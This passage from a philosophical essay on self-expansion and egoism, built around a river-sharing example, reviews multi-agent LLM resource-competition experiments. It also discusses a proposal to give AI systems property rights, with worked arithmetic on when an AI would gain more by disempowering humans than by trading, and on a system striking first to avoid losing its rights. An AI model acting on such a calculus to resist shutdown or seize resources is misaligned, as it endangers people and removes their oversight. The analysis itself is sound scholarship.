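All these arguments give Ada a reason for restraint only toward people who can help or hurt her. Moehler notes that contractarian theories in the Hobbesian tradition assume that people are equal enough by nature to threaten one another. Suppose one of the ten farmers, Carl, is bedridden and has no family. If Ada takes his water, he can't retaliate next season, so she has no future loss to weigh against her gain. The encyclopedia gives the example of a drowning person whom one could easily save. Most people think the duty to save him doesn't depend on whether he or any onlooker could ever return the favour or take revenge. An egoist who cooperates only for advantage has no such duty.

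Carl may still be safe. Ben might refuse to trade with someone who robs the sick, or a government might protect everyone's water. Hobbes observed that weak people can become dangerous by joining together. But these protections depend on other people having the strength and a motive to act, and Ben may instead have a motive to help rob Carl. He and Ada could make peace by agreeing to divide Carl's water between them.

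Gauthier's proviso would forbid that theft, but it wouldn't require anyone to bring Carl food, because he would have had no more food if the others hadn't been there. Gauthier accepted that a morality based on mutual benefit leaves out animals and people born with severe disabilities. People who don't exist yet are in an even weaker position, because they can't trade or join an alliance. Ada and Ben could keep every promise to each other and still use up the groundwater that the valley's farmers will need in a hundred years.

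## Competition for resources among AI agents

Hobbes's case for peace relies on the facts that people need sleep and allies and that no one is strong enough to be safe from everyone else. An AI agent, a program that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions on its own, may not share these limits. Since 2024, researchers have put agents built on large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots, into simulated fisheries, farms and job markets to see how they compete. The agents often ruin the resources they share, but in many cases they do so because they misjudge those resources or follow a selfish instruction, not because rivalry forces them to.

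### Chips, electricity and money

A trained AI model is a file that any number of computers can copy, so it is non-rival, like a recipe. Running it takes chip time, electricity and the money to pay for both, which are rival because what one agent uses is not available to another. An agent that grows by running more copies of itself therefore needs additional rival goods for each one.

The supply of these goods is growing fast. In October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimated in *Data Insights*, a series from the research group Epoch AI, that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI put growth in 2023 at roughly sixfold. These figures cover new chips, not all the chips in use. AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts of power, which Epoch AI's *AI data centers* compares to the consumption of New York State.

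Increasing the supply of computing power can end a shortage if each agent needs only a fixed amount, but agents that each want as much as they can get will still be in conflict.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) mention in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* that crawlers competing to download training data for language models accidentally took some small code-hosting websites offline by sending them too many requests.

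### Emptying the lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which five agents running the same language model fish from a shared lake. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's capacity of 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses for good. If each agent catches 10 tons from a full lake, the remaining 50 tons double back to 100, so the agents can continue at that rate indefinitely. Two other scenarios, with sheep on a pasture and factories that pollute a river, use the same arithmetic.

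Each agent would get 120 units over twelve months if the group showed restraint, but an average of 20 if the group emptied the lake in the first month. Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models, and most used up the resource within a month or two. The best, GPT-4o, sustained it for the full year in 53.3% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 46.7% and GPT-4-turbo with 40%.

Many of the agents failed to do what best served even their own aims, so most of this is probably not Parfit's collective self-defeat, though it looks similar. The instructions in GovSim did not tell agents to be greedy, and even a selfish agent has a reason to leave enough fish for later months. When a model had to choose a sustainable catch with no group to consider, it succeeded at most 30% of the time. Differences in this skill accounted for 92% of the variation in how long the models made the resource last, so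 many of the agents apparently ruined the lake because they did not understand how much fishing it could sustain.

One variation more closely resembles the individual version of self-expansion. Four GPT-4o agents fished together for three months before a newcomer joined them with instructions to maximize its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the average gain per agent fell from 66 units to 35. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch at first but cut back after the others talked to it.

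Piatti and colleagues also tested a version of the question "What if everybody did that?", which Levine and colleagues had studied in people. They added a sentence to each agent's memory stating that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. On average, this increased survival by 4 months, gain by 29 units and efficiency, the share of the possible harvest that the agents obtained, by 24%. But the sentence also contained the exact sustainable limit, which many models could not work out. The improvement may have come from that number rather than from thinking about what everyone might do. Giving another group of agents the number alone would help separate the two explanations.

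### Agents with orders to maximize

Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, gave agents goals that closely resemble the universal and total versions. Five small language models each had a stock of energy that shrank as they produced text, faster for the larger models. They earned energy by answering quiz questions, which the simulation treated as jobs. An agent that ran out shut down until another agent donated energy. Each agent's goal was to maximize its own energy in one condition and the total energy of all five in the other.

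In the main experiment, which lasted 30 simulated days, the agents with the selfish goal never donated. The three smaller models survived every run, while the two larger ones always ran out of energy, after an average of about 14 and 5 days. With the shared goal, agents donated energy to revive others, nearly always the two larger models, which then stayed active for an average of 19 and 10 days. But some of the smaller donors ran out, and none of the five models earned more than it spent. These agents had the same aim as the total version, which sent water to the farmer with the best soil in the river example, but they pursued it badly by sending energy to the models that made the worst use of it.

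The agents with the selfish goal rarely attacked one another. Hansen and colleagues let them spend 10 units of energy to make a job worthless to everyone, but only one agent did so, four times. Even when the researchers cut the jobs from 12 a day to 6, the three smaller models survived every run with the selfish goal.

This is weak evidence that selfish agents are peaceful. Sabotage uses energy and earns none, so an agent that wants only more energy has little reason to choose it. An agent that wanted more energy *than the others* might have behaved differently. There were also six jobs for five agents, so each could take a different one. The agents did show some rivalry in the advice they gave before each day's choices. Those with the selfish goal more often recommended the same job to several others, who would have to split the reward if they succeeded.

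### Small groups and large ones

Willis and colleagues studied much larger groups, with up to 256 programs playing one another. They had three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, write strategies with either a selfish or a collective attitude for three games, and then turn the strategies into code. This produced 9,216 programs.

In the public goods game, each player either keeps 1 unit or puts it into a fund that doubles it and divides the result equally among all the players. Everyone gets 2 units if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. In a group of four, a contributor gets back half of her unit, so she would be 0.5 better off keeping it. In a group of 64, she gets back about 0.03 and would gain about 0.97 by keeping it. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma again, and the gain from keeping the unit grows with the size of the group.

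The other two games are the collective risk game, in which everyone benefits if at least half the players contribute, and the common pool game, in which players draw on a resource that regrows but can run out.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each ran one AI assistant. Users tended to copy the model and attitude of those who earned more. The table gives the results near the end of 2,000 rounds of copying. Welfare ranges from 0%, the lowest total the players could have earned, to 100%, the highest.

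| Game | Users with a collective attitude, groups of 4 | Users with a collective attitude, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues suggest that cooperation lasts longer in small groups because some small groups happen to consist entirely of cooperators, who can earn enough to attract imitators. A group of 64 is much less likely to consist entirely of cooperators.

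A selfish attitude did not always lead to selfish play. In the public goods game, groups of only Gemini's selfish strategies still did well, because those strategies contributed far more often than the other models' selfish strategies in every round except the last. GPT's selfish strategies came close to the worst possible result.

The players could not talk to or recognize each other, so they could not make agreements or choose trustworthy partners as Gauthier's constrained maximizers do. When Piatti and colleagues prevented the AI agents in GovSim from talking to each other, overuse rose by 22%. The results for large groups therefore apply better to assistants that share a service anonymously than to agents that can negotiate.

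### Whether newer models hold back more

Newer models seem less likely to make huge individual catches, but groups of them still take too much. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) adapted the GovSim fishery for eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3. In the 2024 tests, 10.8% of GPT-4o's choices exceeded what the whole group could sustainably take, and for most other models the figure was between 20% and 47%. In Rehm's experiments it was never above 1.08%.

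Each of Rehm's five agents needed 7 units of fish a round, or 35 for the group, and starved if it could not cover a shortfall from savings. In some runs the agents could write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. The next table shows the share of runs in which the group lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved.

| Lake | Sustainable catch per round | Success without laws | Success with laws |
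|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Tight | Falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too small | Falls to 28 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The improvement from laws on the abundant lake was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for six comparisons. On the tight lake, the early surplus was just enough to cover the later shortage, but the agents rarely saved it.

Comparing the 52.5% with GPT-4o's 53.3% doesn't show whether models have progressed, because the older figure combines three scenarios and GovSim's agents could not starve. If success requires only that the fishery last and at least one agent survive, Rehm's agents succeeded in 72.5% of runs on the abundant lake without laws. Results in that setting also varied greatly between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 destroyed the lake in all five of its runs, while GPT-5.4 Mini kept every agent alive in all five.

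The smallest lake resembles the drought in which two people have water for one. A catch of 28 units feeds exactly four of the five agents, so the group cannot support all its members without outside resources. The agents often proposed laws to expel members but seldom passed them. Two changes each raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%, or 11 runs out of 40. The first was letting the models reason at length before acting, which made them more willing to expel members. In all 11 successful runs, the group shrank through expulsions, and Rehm did not count the expelled members as starved. The second change was starting the group with a reserve of 100 units. In 10 of those 11 successes, all five agents survived by sharing the reserve, so they did not need to expel anyone.

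The evidence on whether reasoning makes models more cooperative is mixed. Rehm cites earlier reports that models that are more capable or better at reasoning cooperate less in social dilemmas. But in a simulated commons in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), groups running the reasoning model deepseek-r1 lasted significantly longer than groups running any other model. Many of the newer models in these experiments are the smaller, cheaper models in their families, so the strongest models of 2026 may behave differently.

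Another limit is that all GovSim agents have the same role and the same right to extract, as *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out. GovSim's results therefore cannot show how an agent would behave if it could take everything, as Ada can with her dam and guards.

### Sovereigns in software

In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the path from war to government that Hobbes described. Nine agents running GPT-3.5 each started with 2 units of food and 10 of land, and ate 1 unit of food a day. An agent could farm, trade, rob or donate. The victim of a robbery could resist or concede. A victim that conceded became the robber's permanent subordinate, and the robber was supposed to protect it from others.

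In all four baseline runs, every agent ended up under a single ruler, in one run by day 21. Across 85 runs, robbery fell from 39% of actions before the agents united to 4% afterwards, while farming rose from 48% to 74% and trade from 13% to 23%. Agents that could remember only one day took more than 90 days on average to unite under one ruler, perhaps because they forgot who had beaten them.

The rules explain much of this outcome. A subordinate could not refuse a superior's demands or leave for another protector, so the chains of command could merge but never break up. The prompt also gave the agents the psychology Hobbes attributed to people, describing each as self-centred, suspicious of strangers and usually more concerned with glory than with staying alive.

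Food was less scarce than the war might suggest. A day's farming produced food equal to the agent's land multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1. An agent with 10 units of land would produce 5 units of food on average, five times what it ate. Glory and greed probably gave these agents more reason to rob than hunger did.

*Escaping the State of Nature* (Long, 2019), an undergraduate thesis, used programs that had never processed any of Hobbes's writing. They used Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much reward each action will bring. Four programs moved around a board of 16 squares, and each earned 1 point per turn for every square it held. A program that invaded another's square gained 10 points, and the program it invaded lost 25. The programs kept invading one another, scored little better than programs that moved at random, and improved only slowly and erratically.

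Long then made three changes based on Hobbes:

- Each program learned from the others' experience as well as its own.
- A majority vote could commit all four to staying where they were and farming.
- A sovereign rewarded everyone after a successful vote, and those who had voted for peace lost points if the vote failed.

In three trials, invasions fell to zero. The thesis gives some evidence that simple reward-seeking agents can get stuck in something like Hobbes's war without any human text to imitate, at least when invasion increases their reward. It gives less evidence about how they might escape, because Long supplied the institutions and made the majority's decision binding on everyone else.

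### Goals from a prompt

None of these agents held self-expansion as a moral principle; the researchers gave them goals through prompts or rewards. Five agents that each maximize their own energy do what the universal version of the principle requires, but they can do so without judging that every agent ought to. The experiments can therefore show some effects of many agents pursuing their own growth, but not whether the principle is defensible.

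Models' behaviour can also change greatly with the prompt. In a separate test, Rehm asked models to vote on a law that would remove them from the group when the lake was too small. They approved it 34% of the time with no added note on the ballot. A short note about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and a note urging self-interest lowered it to 2.5%. Votes that change so easily are hard to attribute to a settled principle, selfish or otherwise.

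Language models may also be repeating what people have written. Their training text almost certainly includes *Leviathan*, or at least summaries of it, and explanations of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If a prompt describes a world of suspicious, glory-seeking individuals, a model can continue with the familiar plot. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) describes a survival contest whose prompt gives agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet no advice on strategy or cooperation, but the agents could still draw on hints in their training text.

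This doubt applies most strongly to *Artificial Leviathan*. It explains the collapses in GovSim less well, since the usual moral of stories about overfishing is to catch less. It also explains little of the difference between groups of 4 and 64 in the public goods game, because under the game's payoff rules contributing is less worthwhile in a larger group, whatever the players have learned.

### Rights that could make trade possible

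Future AI systems might have goals that nobody gave them in a prompt. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that humans and capable AI systems with conflicting goals would by default face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Humans could shut down or retrain the systems, and the systems could try to disempower humans.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems some of the private rights that corporations already have, namely the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. If a system cannot enforce a contract, it has little reason to work first and trust a human to pay later. If it cannot own anything, payment is worth little to it. With these rights, humans and AI systems could make many small trades, and the prospect of more trade would give each a reason to leave the other alone. Salib and Goldstein think a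 right not to suffer needless harm would do much less for human safety, because it would not create this shared interest.

The earlier repeated game can illustrate the idea. An attack brought Ada 5 units at once and permanent control worth 4 units in every later season, while peace brought only 3 a season, so attacking was better however patient she was. Now suppose Ada is an AI system and trade with humans raises her gain from peace to 4.5 units a season. With *w* again standing for the value of a unit next season compared with one now, peace is at least as good as attacking when:

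4.5 ≥ 5 − *w*, so *w* ≥ 0.5

A patient system would then keep the peace even if it didn't care about humans. But this depends on humans having something to sell. If the system learns to do their work itself, and control also becomes worth 4.5 units a season, attacking is better at every possible value of *w*.

Two parties may gain from trade even if one is better at everything, since the stronger party can concentrate on what it does best, but this does not make the weaker party safe. Suppose a person's work is worth 5 units a day to an AI system, while the land and electricity that keep her alive would let it produce 8. If the system can easily take those resources, it gains more by taking them than by trading with her.

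Property rights could also shift the balance of power over time. An AI system that spends its earnings on chips can do more work, earn more and buy more chips, much as Ada could use this season's water to feed next season's guards. Humans who foresee this may want to repeal the rights while they still can, and a system that expects repeal has a reason to strike first. The proposal would work only if courts enforced AI systems' claims against humans who would rather not pay and remained strong enough to enforce human claims against the systems.

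## Whether self-expansion is a form of egoism

Every reason Ada has had so far not to take Ben's water, such as profitable trade or fear of reprisal, would also restrain an egoist. Many people who admire self-expansion would object to being grouped with egoists. Guyau thought pure egoism mutilates the self, and Naess wanted a self wide enough to include other species. But the universal version of the principle has the same structure as egoism, so a defender has to change it to avoid being grouped with egoists.

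### Growth in place of welfare

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines ethical egoism as the claim that I morally ought to do something if and only if, and because, doing it maximizes my self-interest. Replacing "self-interest" with "growth" in this definition gives the universal version of self-expansion.

How far self-expansion differs from egoism depends on what self-interest is. On a preference theory, self-interest is the satisfaction of a person's desires, usually only her desires about herself. On an objective theory, it is having things such as knowledge or virtue, whether or not she wants them. Hybrid theories combine the two, so that knowledge might do her more good if she also wants it. If an objective theory listed only capacities, power and range of life, the universal version of the self-expansion principle would be ethical egoism.

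If self-interest consists in satisfying one's preferences, egoism and self-expansion can conflict. Suppose a distant province offers Ada ten years in charge of its irrigation works. The job would double her skill and authority, but she would miss her friends and hate nearly every day of it. Egoism would tell her to stay home, while self-expansion would require her to go. The principle can therefore require a person to sacrifice her own happiness. But Ada would be making that sacrifice for her own growth, and Ben's interests would count for as little as before.

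The word "because" in the definition also matters. A teacher might urge her pupils to develop their talents because skilled people do more for their neighbours. Her pupils might act much like self-expansionists, but she is not recommending egoism, since she would want them to stop if their progress began to hurt their neighbours more than it helped them.

The two principles also rank duties in the same way. In an example from the encyclopedia, an egoist who would profit more from helping to refurbish the local opera house than from giving to famine relief has to put the opera house first. Similarly, if Ada could spend a spare month either building a laboratory where she will later study or digging a well for a village she will never see again, under the universal version she ought to build the laboratory, even if the villagers badly need water.

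Like ethical egoism, the universal version of self-expansion can be consistent and still give other people no moral weight of their own, even though its goal is growth rather than welfare.

### Guyau's overflowing life

Guyau argued that growth itself leads to generosity. He thought life needs to produce and give as well as take in, and wrote that "living means spending as much as it does acquiring." In his view, people need to have children, and a mind can no more keep its ideas to itself than a flame can stay shut in. Guyau called this tendency "moral fecundity" and believed it united egoism and altruism, at least to some extent.

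He also described a different motive from the egoist's. He complained that utilitarians treat a living being like a financier who adds up profits and losses. In his view, people use their stored strength because it has to come out, and pleasure results. If Ada tells the whole valley about her watering schedule because she can't keep a good idea to herself, she isn't calculating what she will gain.

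This makes Guyau's generous person unselfish, but it also means his theory offers little guidance. If expansion is a force that causes people to act, it explains why Ada gives when she feels the urge, but it gives her no reason to share when she doesn't feel it. Guyau knew this. He admitted that the struggle for life still broke out often in his own time, and he asked what could bring a person to sacrifice herself if no moral law commanded it. Part of his answer was that people love risk. He added that a moment of love and sacrifice can be so intense that it is worth more than years of ordinary life, in which case even dying for others can expand one's life.

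Guyau goes beyond egoism in how he can justify sacrificing one's life. As the encyclopedia points out, egoists can justify many small sacrifices as investments, but they can't justify a soldier throwing himself on a grenade to save others, because he gets nothing back later. Guyau could say that the soldier lived more in that second than he would have in the thirty years he gave up.

Counting a soldier's decision to throw himself on a grenade as self-expansion requires a very flexible idea of growth. The encyclopedia describes a similar problem for psychological egoism, the theory that everyone ultimately aims only at their own welfare. Its defenders can insist that the soldier did what he most wanted and so acted in his own interest, but then he was no less selfish than a soldier who pushes a comrade onto the grenade. Similarly, if any sufficiently intense act counts as expansion, both soldiers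 may have expanded their lives, and the principle gives no reason to prefer the one who sacrificed himself.

### Nietzsche's opposite conclusion

Nietzsche started from a similar premise and reached nearly the opposite view. In section 259 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, he held that life is essentially appropriation, injury and the overpowering of whatever is foreign and weaker. He considered it good manners for people of similar strength and worth who belong to one group to refrain from hurting and exploiting one another. But he thought a society that made such restraint its basic principle would be denying life. In his view, even a healthy aristocracy whose members treat one another as equals must hurt and exploit outsiders.

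Guyau and Nietzsche both believed that living things expand by nature, but Guyau emphasized what they give out and Nietzsche what they take in. An apple tree, which feeds the birds that spread its seeds, fits Guyau's view, while a strangler fig, which often kills the tree it grows on, fits Nietzsche's. Guyau's comparison of life to fire could support either view, since a fire keeps going by spreading but burns what it spreads to. Guyau himself wrote that people are "invaders and invaded on all sides".

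Overflowing generosity cannot settle whether self-expansion is a form of egoism, because Nietzsche's nobles are generous too. In the next section of his book, he described the noble person as helping the unfortunate out of an excess of power, with little or no pity. Ada could divert Ben's stream, grow a huge crop and invite the whole valley to a feast. She would have taken in and given out a great deal, but Ben would still have lost his farm.

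Guyau had given up any moral law above life, so he proposed that a larger and more complete life should regulate a smaller and less complete one. This doesn't settle the disagreement, because people can still disagree about what makes a life larger. If power does, then Ada, with her dam and guards, should regulate Ben. If sympathy does, she should restrain herself for his sake, but the rule then depends on the value of sympathy, which doesn't follow from the idea of expansion. Guyau also argued that people with more inner strength have a greater obligation to act. But on his account, the strength to seize a dam also creates pressure to use it.

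Perhaps facts about human beings favour Guyau, who believed that evolution was making people's pleasures more sociable. The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues found that people who feel more empathy help more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they then tested several selfish explanations of this result, including the idea that people help to feel pleased with themselves. The mood of participants with high empathy depended on whether they believed someone needed help, not on whether they had given it themselves.

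That result is a problem for the view that giving is mainly a display of power, since someone displaying power should care a great deal about being the giver. These participants seem to have wanted another person's trouble to end, whoever ended it. That is also awkward for Guyau, because their concern looks genuine but doesn't much resemble a life overflowing into others.

In *Morality and the Philosophy of Life*, Ansell-Pearson (2014) compares Guyau with his French contemporary Henri Bergson, who believed that humans have an instinct for war. Ansell-Pearson prefers Bergson, who drew on people's experience as well as biology to explain ethical life. The comparison with Nietzsche supports this preference, because siding with Guyau over Nietzsche requires believing that Ben's life matters whether or not Ada's expands, and biology alone doesn't establish that.

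### Naess and the widening self

Naess accepted that people act for themselves and tried to enlarge what "themselves" covers. Naess (1977), in *Notes on the Methodology of Normative Systems*, set out a philosophy with a single top norm, "Self-realization!" He used the exclamation mark for norms, which urge people to think or act in some way, and a full stop for hypotheses. The norm could refer to realizing the narrow ego, the self in the ordinary sense, or the Self with a capital S, which he connected with the Sanskrit *ātman*, or universal self. He meant the last of these. In one version of his system, he extended the norm to every living thing as follows:

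1. Self-realization!
2. The more Self-realization people attain, the more broadly and deeply they identify with others.
3. The more they attain, the more any further increase depends on the Self-realization of others.
4. Nobody's Self-realization can be complete unless everybody's is.
5. Self-realization for all living beings!

In *Self Realization*, a lecture given in Australia, Naess (1986) explained identification with a story. Forty years earlier, he had been looking at two chemicals through a microscope when a flea jumped off a passing lemming and landed in the acid. It took many minutes to die. Naess felt compassion, which he thought was possible only because he first saw himself in the flea. He defined a person's ecological self as whatever that person identifies with. Most people already identify with family and friends enough that they would rather not eat a big cake alone, and he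 hoped they could come to feel the same about other species and landscapes.

He considered this more reliable than asking people to be unselfish. People who feel they are sacrificing their interests for nature will probably not keep it up for long, whereas people who have widened their selves protect nature as they would their own bodies. He therefore wanted people to widen the self, and was content to leave self-love as their motive.

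Under scarcity, step 4 is the weakest part of the argument. If a river can't support every living thing that depends on it, nobody's Self-realization can be complete, and the step provides no basis for deciding whom to help in the meantime. Steps 2 and 3 are claims about how people mature and may not be true of everyone. If a brilliant recluse could keep extending her powers without anyone else flourishing, the argument would give her no reason to care about the flea.

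### Plumwood's objection

The philosopher Val Plumwood made the best-known case that Naess and his followers had not escaped egoism. Her article *Nature, Self, and Gender* (1991; reprinted in Attfield 2008) found three ideas of the self in deep ecology, the movement Naess founded.

Some deep ecologists deny any real boundary between a person and the rest of nature. The activist John Seed, for instance, described himself as part of the rainforest protecting itself. Plumwood replied that if everything is one, people are just as much one with the bulldozer as with the rainforest. A person who feels at one with the forest also might not adopt its needs, since she could equally well mistake her own needs for the forest's.

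Other deep ecologists, and often Naess, think of the self as expanding through identification. Plumwood called this "an enlargement and an extension of egoism", because on this view others count morally only so far as the self has absorbed them, and their differences from it are ignored. Suppose Ada regards Ben's orchard as part of herself. She prunes his trees and floods the ground every June, as she would her own, and never asks what he had planned for it. She means well, but she can't take good care of Ben without noticing that he wants things she doesn't.

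Plumwood also criticized the ideal of rising above personal attachments to identify impartially with the whole cosmos. She quoted Cecilia Blacktooth, a Native American woman explaining why her people would not give up their land. Blacktooth said that their fathers were buried there and that the best place in the world would not be as good. An impartial love of the cosmos excludes that kind of attachment to a particular place.

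In her later book *Feminism and the Mastery of Nature*, Plumwood traced the problem to an assumption that people must either serve themselves or sacrifice themselves. A good friend does neither. She helps because of her character and what the friendship means to her, without feeling it as a duty or thinking of her friend as part of herself. *Notes on “Self-Realization”*, a critical commentary on Naess's lecture, also faults the lecture for a narrow idea of ethics, taken mainly from Kant.

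Naess's defenders have some good replies. *On "Self-Realization"* describes the wide Self as unselfish because it considers the lives and potential of non-human beings. Valera (2018), in *Home, Ecological Self and Self-Realization*, argues that Naess never meant to do away with separate individuals. Plumwood acknowledged that in some of his later writing Naess seems to use "identification" to mean only empathy, or taking another's interests as one's own. But she argued that the enlarged Self is then unnecessary, because a person can simply care about the tiger.

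Whether Naess's view is egoism seems to depend on whether he cares about the flea because it is part of his self, or whether it is part of his self only in the sense that he cares about it. In the first case, his reason is still his own good, though his self now includes more. In the second, his concern is for the flea, and calling it self-realization gives no further reason for that concern. In the 1986 lecture he leaned toward the first view, since he held that compassion requires identification.

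### Two wide selves and one river

Naess was also a mountaineer. According to a story printed with his lecture, he once tied himself high on the wall of a Norwegian fjord and refused to come down until the authorities dropped their plans for a dam. He evidently identified with the fjord, but an engineer who grew up in a village without electricity might have identified just as deeply with the people who needed the dam.

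The same could happen on Ada and Ben's river. Suppose Ada identifies with the forest and the salmon upstream, which need 70 units of water. Ben identifies with the children and orchards of a village downstream, which need 60. Neither wants any water for personal use, but together they want 130 units from a river that carries 100.

Widening the self may even make such a dispute harder to settle. Warwick Fox, a deep ecologist whom Plumwood quotes, described ecological resistance as another name for self-defence, and people usually feel entitled to fight harder in self-defence than for profit. Ada could see giving up some of her own crops as generous, but she may feel that giving up the salmon's water would betray them.

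If Ada and Ben both keep widening their selves until each cares equally about the salmon, the forest, the orchards and the children, they will want the same division of the water, provided they agree on the facts. But by then both have adopted the total version. Before that, they may care about different things, or about the same things to different degrees, so they can still want different divisions of the water.

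Naess did not expect identification to settle real disputes by itself. *Self-Realization in Mixed Communities of Humans, Bears, Sheep, and Wolves* (Naess, 1979) describes how southern Norway dealt with bears that killed sheep. An expert examined the carcass and could usually tell which bear was responsible, and the owner received compensation. Before anyone condemned the bear, people considered how many sheep it had killed, whether it killed for food, and whether it had strayed into sheep country or the sheep had wandered deep into bear country. This system relies on evidence, territory and compensation, so even a sheep farmer with a very narrow self could accept it.

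In another case, Naess relied on closeness. He thought that if his little daughter were starving and the only food was the last tiger on earth, some people would consider it their duty to save her whatever the consequences for tigers, though not by killing a neighbour. He allowed for this by stipulating that one being's right to live and blossom does not automatically rule out another's justification for killing it. That may be reasonable, but it means that all living beings can have an equal right in principle even if some of them are sacrificed in every conflict.

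### Adding up everyone's growth

The 1979 article also stated the basic norm as "potential ought to be maximally realized", without specifying whose potential. Taken literally, this is close to the total version. Naess saw that it could support sacrificing a less complex being rather than a more complex one, since less potential would be lost. He expected readers to be disgusted when they realized what such measurements would mean if applied rigidly among human beings, and he warned that social Darwinism was "just around the corner".

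The river example supports him, since under the total version Ada's better soil was enough for her to get all the water and the other farmers none.

The result is less extreme if each additional unit helps less than the last. Suppose Ada and Ben are the only farmers left on the river. Let Ada's share be *x* and Ben's *y*, with *x* + *y* = 100, and let Ada's growth be 2√*x* and Ben's √*y*. An extra unit then adds about 1/√*x* to Ada's growth and 1/(2√*y*) to Ben's. The total is highest when these are equal, since otherwise moving some water would increase it:

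1/√*x* = 1/(2√*y*), so √*x* = 2√*y*, and *x* = 4*y*

Ada therefore gets 80 units and Ben 20. The table compares this with some other ways to divide the river.

| Division (Ada, Ben) | Ada's growth | Ben's growth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Ada (100, 0) | 20.0 | 0.0 | 20.0 |
| Highest total (80, 20) | 17.9 | 4.5 | 22.4 |
| Equal water (50, 50) | 14.1 | 7.1 | 21.2 |
| Equal growth (20, 80) | 8.9 | 8.9 | 17.9 |

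Ada gets twice as much growth as Ben from the same amount of water, so she receives four times as much water. If she got three times as much growth, she would receive nine times as much water, or 90 units to Ben's 10. The division that gives them equal growth is the exact reverse of the one that gives the highest total growth.

Diminishing returns do not always protect Ben from losing everything. Suppose he dies if he gets fewer than 25 units of water, and Ada's growth is now 4√*x*. Giving him 25 units produces total growth of about 39.6, while giving Ada the whole river produces 40. The total version then requires letting Ben die to gain less than half a unit of growth.

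The other farmer could lose all his water even if he is exactly as productive as Ada. Some kinds of growth speed up as they go, as Hobbes thought power did. If there are 100 units of water and each farmer's growth equals the square of his or her share, equal shares produce 2,500 each, or 5,000 in total, while giving everything to one farmer produces 10,000. The total version therefore requires one of them to have the whole river, but gives no reason to choose one over the other.

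The total may also depend on how many agents there are. If *n* identical farmers share 100 units of water equally, and each farmer's growth is the square root of the water received, the total growth is 10√*n*. Ten farmers produce about 31.6 units of growth, a hundred produce 100, and ten thousand produce 1,000, but each of the ten thousand grows by only a tenth of a unit. If the total version counts agents that people could bring into existence, it favours a very large population of barely growing farmers over a small one that thrives. Parfit called a similar result for happiness the repugnant conclusion.

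### What is left of the self

The total version ends the conflict between Ada's aims and Ben's. If both accept it, both want her to have 80 units and him to have 20, and Ben has as much reason as Ada to open her gate. But he needs to trust the figures, because a farmer who only pretended to adopt the principle could get more water by exaggerating what she did with her share.

But the agreement arises because Ben no longer gives his own growth special importance. Suppose he has a free evening and could add 10 units to his own growth by practising a skill, or 11 to a stranger's by teaching her. On the total version, he ought to teach her, and if there is always another stranger who would gain slightly more than he would, he ought never to practise at all. Ethical egoism at least avoids this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts it in egoism's favour that people may keep a good such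 as a job even if someone else would benefit slightly more from it. Most people agree that they may, and the universal version also allows it, but the total version does not.

Defenders can answer that people usually know their own talents best and have to do their own learning, so under the total version they should often work on themselves. This is true of skills that need little besides practice. However, it makes self-development a useful division of labour, justified only while it raises the total. When Ada and Ben need the same water, Ben has no reason to promote his own growth except that it adds to the sum. This principle resembles utilitarianism, but it counts growth instead of happiness, and it gives no special weight to one's own growth.

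In the earlier example based on Brink, Ada and Ben kept wanting more water than there was until each gave the other's growth full weight. A compromise in which people care about everyone's growth but give their own some extra weight would therefore not have resolved their conflict.

A defender of self-expansion therefore has to choose between an agent-relative and an agent-neutral principle. If Ada keeps her own growth as a special aim, her principle is agent-relative and has egoism's main problems: Ben counts only so far as he affects her growth, and the principle doesn't settle which of them should give way. If she gives up that aim, her principle is agent-neutral and does settle who gives way, but she then has to explain to Ben why reaching the highest total justifies leaving him with 20 units of water, or none.

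## Principles of fairness for rival claims

Ada could keep her own growth as her aim and accept a second principle that settles how much of the river she may use for it. In *A Theory of Justice*, the philosopher John Rawls (1999) argued that people need such a principle when they make conflicting claims on moderately scarce things. The claims need not be selfish. Rawls observed that the ideals of saints and heroes can clash as irreconcilably as any other interests. The conflict between Ada's salmon and Ben's village is an example.

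### Rawls's five conditions

Rawls listed five formal conditions for a principle that is to settle such claims:

1. It is general, so people can state it without proper names or descriptions rigged to fit one person.
2. It is universal in application. It holds for everyone, and people judge it by what would happen if everyone complied.
3. It is public, so everyone knows that everyone accepts it.
4. It puts conflicting claims in order.
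5. It is final. Nobody can appeal against it to custom or self-interest.

"Everyone is to serve Ada's interests" fails the test of generality because it names her, although all ten farmers could obey it. A free-rider's rule, "Everyone is to act justly except Ada, if she chooses not to", fails for the same reason. Rawls uses "general egoism" for the principle that everyone may, or ought to, advance his own interests as he pleases. This principle names nobody, so it passes the test, as does the universal version of self-expansion.

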